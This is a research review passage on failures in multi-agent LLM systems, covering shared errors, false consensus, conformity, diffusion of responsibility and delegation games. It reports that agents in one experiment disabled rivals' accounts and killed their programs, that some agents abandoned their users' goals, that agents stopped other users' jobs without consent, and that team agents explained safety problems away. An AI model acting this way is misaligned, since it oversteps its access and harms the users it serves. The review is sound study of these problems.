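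Their measurements fit this pattern. Across 15 open-weight models, both models in a pair accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same family. With a second kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 against 8.4 per cent. Chen found that a more varied group beat a more uniform one of equal quality, so variety seems to help when it doesn't reduce accuracy. But a designer who replaces a good checker with a worse one from another company, just for variety, may do more harm than good.

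Using probes to read verdicts from activations instead of text lowered false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text. Probe verdicts are slightly closer to evidence about shared reasoning than text verdicts are, but the verdict a probe reads may not be the one that guides the model's answer.

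Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check for shared mistakes that needs no answer key. A tester pairs each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two agents each accept both claims, they certainly share a mistake. The check detects nothing if both agents accept only the false claim, so two robots that consistently believe a warning lamp causes overheating would pass.

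### How discussion leads to false consensus

Agents that start with different answers can still come to agree on a wrong one. Reid and colleagues call this false consensus when the agents also reinforce each other's error, and describe two ways it can happen. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake from the start, or they may adopt what looks like the majority answer.

In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round of discussion they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 23.9 per cent of them. On engineering questions, ending the discussion as soon as all the agents agreed gave the right answer 82.6 per cent of the time and a unanimous wrong answer the other 17.4 per cent.

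An agent can be right to change its answer, though. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested five GPT-4o agents, which first answered questions alone. In a control, they reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer. Agents that kept their answer in the control adopted a peer's answer 29.3 per cent of the time when they were shown their peers' answers instead. Some of these changes corrected a mistake, some introduced one, and others replaced one wrong answer with another. A designer who counts only how many agents converge can't distinguish these cases.

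These debate studies varied what agents saw of each other's answers but did not vary whether the agents reasoned alike. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined reasoning more directly. Its agents answered questions that depend on an intermediate fact. For example, naming the currency used in Kyoto requires knowing which country Kyoto is in. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer that depended on a different intermediate fact. The study used the Jacobian lens to read which facts the agents represented as they answered.

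In all four models, agents that gave in still represented their original intermediate fact, even when they could no longer see their earlier answer. They also represented the fact behind their peers' answer. The group's answers matched, but these agents had not simply replaced one premise with the other, so the unanimous answer was not a sign of model alignment.

One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 89 per cent of questions when the earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8 per cent when it was visible. Keeping each agent's first answer in view may therefore be an easy safeguard, though a result from one small model is weak evidence for it.

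Agents may also converge when no choice is more correct than another. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. Each agent held one of two meaningless options, saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. It had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. Most models tended to adopt the more popular option, and whole groups often settled on the same one.

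Llama 3 70B agents could reach consensus in groups of up to about 30 and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still managed it in groups of 1,000, the largest the researchers tried. De Marzo warns that individually aligned agents could settle into a collectively misaligned state just by conforming. The experiment shows how this might happen, but the agents chose between harmless options, and the researchers didn't vary the agents' goals or causal models.

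### When identical agents need to differ

Similar agents also get in each other's way when they should be doing different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity, and each constantly sent requests to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

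*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied this kind of problem by varying what the agents had in common. Groups of nine agents could send requests to two options, A and B. A group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. Every agent in a group saw the same record of past successes. In one condition, all nine also saw the same random number, and in another, each saw a different one.

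The different numbers hardly changed one model's overall preference. It sent 158 of 216 requests to A, compared with 160 without them. Both averages were between six and seven requests per group, which was about right. But with different numbers, the agents' choices within each group were less correlated, and nine of the 24 groups reached a combination that completed every job. This directly tests shared inputs, but not shared goals or causal models. A little randomness helped here, as it did with the adaptive agents that kept copying each other's corrections, and better reasoning might not have.

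A common goal can still help a team. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a forum where they could coordinate. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents that searched assigned sections independently found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. Roughly half of the team's finds were outside the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Inside that code, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws. The team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, though their shared instruction didn't require them to.

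### Why a shared goal may not be enough

An agent that fails to find a security flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work, but in most other teamwork one agent's failure is more likely to affect the rest. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 records from seven systems that did programming, mathematics and general tasks.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
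|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

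"Misalignment" here means a breakdown in coordination, so the figure of 32.3 per cent doesn't measure how often the agents had conflicting goals or causal models. The most common kind of misalignment, an agent acting against its own reasoning, could just as well happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring a partner's input together made up less than 3 per cent of failures.

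In one recorded case, an agent knew that an app's username had to be a phone number but didn't tell its supervisor, which kept trying to log in with an email address and didn't ask what was wrong. Cemri and colleagues attribute such failures to agents' poor understanding of what their partners need to know. In each run they recorded, all the agents used the same language model, so sharing a model wasn't enough to prevent these failures.

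The study tried two changes to ChatDev, a simulated software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and checking the program against its overall purpose raised it by 15.6. The study did not vary what the agents shared. It also used older models, mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may show a different mix of failures.

#### Diffusion of responsibility

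More recently, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team, using the same model and task for both. It had five Claude models write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

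In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and eight coders wrote one part each. The team's programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So a model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

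Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they found it. Some left the problem to another agent or explained it away. This is partly a side effect of developers training agents to stay within their assigned task, which is desirable.

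The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team and calculated how much of each gain these three behaviours explained. The table shows averages across the five models.

| Change from the basic team | Gain in share of cases caught | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
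| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Adding one helped most models, but unevenly. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the safety document, which described what the whole system had to achieve. By itself, the document helped only modestly and inconsistently. Using both was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks, although Opus 4.6 was still 8 points behind a single agent in the news task.

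Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat on sepsis but was unreliable overall. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either, as one would expect if the trouble is that each agent can leave the problem to someone else.

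In further tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious requests such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and adding a document raised the score further. With several other models, teams scored little or no lower than a single agent even without these changes.

These agents all had the same base model and the same two stated goals. The experiment mainly varied who was responsible, so it is only indirect evidence about shared reasoning. The safety document comes closest to a direct test, because it gave everyone the same written account of the goal. It apparently made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program but no more likely to test the whole program. Agreeing on what matters seems to have a different effect from giving someone the authority to act on it.

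These results call for caution because the researchers treat the single agent's choice as the right one, and a higher safety score always costs more money. They also did not control the three behaviours separately, so the calculation can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

### Same model, different facts or instructions

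Even when copies of a model share a goal, they may not pool their information. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on a choice between two options, such as two companies to invest in. All four agents had the same facts favouring the wrong option, but each fact that should have decided the matter was held by only one agent. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

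The agents could evidently reason well enough from the full set of facts. The groups failed because agents didn't mention what only they knew, or didn't press it once a consensus had formed. This experiment varied how the facts were distributed, so it is also indirect evidence, but it suggests that copies of one model would gain more from pooling observations than from becoming even more alike.

Telling agents to trust each other more wouldn't be a safe solution. In another test, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. To do well on both tests, an agent must avoid dismissing a lone dissenter without believing an unreliable scout.

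Anthropic also gave three copies of one model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some disabled their rivals' accounts or wrote scripts that kept shutting down the rivals' programs. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although one agent had sometimes locked the others out first.

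This is one of the few experiments that set agents' goals directly, but it had no comparison group with a common goal. It still shows that a common base model does little to prevent conflict between agents when their instructions differ. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest, and the losers let the winner's language stand. This ended the conflict, but it meant two of the three agents abandoned what their users had asked for.

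### Loyalty to a user and cooperation between agents

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, separates problems of control from problems of cooperation. In a delegation game, each user has an agent that acts for them, and the agents affect one another. Users can lose out because an agent doesn't do what its own user wants (control) or because the agents work badly together (cooperation).

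In one example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the coast road 2, but if both cars take the same road, the delay lowers this value for each of them by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| Car 1 takes the coast road | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

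Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. They would average 4 if only one took it. If each car's preferences match its passenger's, both cars have been loyal to their passengers but have cooperated badly with each other.

Suppose that the cars do split up, with car 1 on the motorway, but car 1's passenger wanted the sea view and car 2's passenger was in a hurry. The cars have cooperated well, yet both passengers are worse off than if the cars had swapped routes. Making the cars agree more closely wouldn't help, because neither is pursuing what its passenger wants.

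Control and cooperation can each fail through a lack of alignment or a lack of capability:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The car values speed, but its passenger values the view | The car miscalculates which route suits its passenger |
| Cooperation | Each car wants the motorway to itself | The cars can't plan or communicate well enough to split up |

Sourbut and colleagues measure the alignment between a user and an agent as 1 − ½‖û − u‖, where û and u are their preferences over all outcomes, rescaled so that only the preferences themselves matter. The result is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. They measure agreement among the agents separately, since any combination of the four problems can occur. In general, users can rely on good outcomes only if all four are solved. The theory varies agreement on goals directly, but in abstract games,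 and it doesn't cover whether agents should share a causal model.

### One agent for everyone or one each

When users' requests conflict, a designer could avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had their own agent, using up to five models and 77 scenarios. In all four settings, the users had to share something:

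- researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs
- programmers shared a queue for getting code changes into a release before a deadline
- urgent patients shared a fully booked clinic's calendar
- groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5. Agents in these teams could send each other messages.

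| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Release queue: share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

When one user in a group order or booking made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, a single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. Silent teams, whose agents couldn't send messages, did far worse still in the computing and group-booking settings. But in the clinic, Opus 5's silent team did better than its talking team (81.0 against 69.5 per cent), perhaps because the shared patient notes already contained much of what the agents needed.

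The comparison is only indirect evidence about shared reasoning, because a single agent receives every request in one context and so has more information, no partners to wait for and no particular user to favour. Paliskara and colleagues looked for specific causes by trying to fix them, and each setting needed a different fix.

With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Adding a team lead told to rank jobs by value raised the performance of the Claude teams of four and eight above that of the single agent, but did not do so for the largest teams. This resembles the effect of a safety lead, although here the agents started out representing different users' interests.

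The release queue provides the most direct evidence about a shared goal. Without help, the order in which teams merged changes matched the changes' value for only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs of changes. When the researchers gave the release manager's priorities to a lead and all the agents, and the lead began by cutting the last change, the teams reached 97 per cent of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities and no lead. Sonnet 5 agents also managed without a lead once they had been told to drop the last change, so these teams had mostly lacked a common ranking.

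Missing information explained only some of the failures in the clinic. When patients' details arrived over several calls and an urgent patient missed their deadline, the Opus 5 agent handling that patient had all the relevant facts in 57 per cent of cases, and at least one agent had them in 80 per cent. Opus 5 often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 often suggested an alternative such as a waiting list. Firmer instructions about booking, about acting on what other callers said and about finishing before the call ended raised the success rate to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's rate.

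The group orders failed because the agent placing the order often hadn't read the special request, a problem that agreement about goals would not have fixed. The request had nearly always been sent to that agent, but was in its context only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it placed the order. Reserving the final step for a lead made almost no difference. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 per cent of Opus 5's previously failed runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5 per cent when they only reran them.

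A better result for the group can be worse for one of its members. The best plan for the release queue leaves out one programmer's change, and that programmer might prefer a more stubborn agent. In the computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without the consent of those users' agents between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the group's score would have preferred the agents that interfered.
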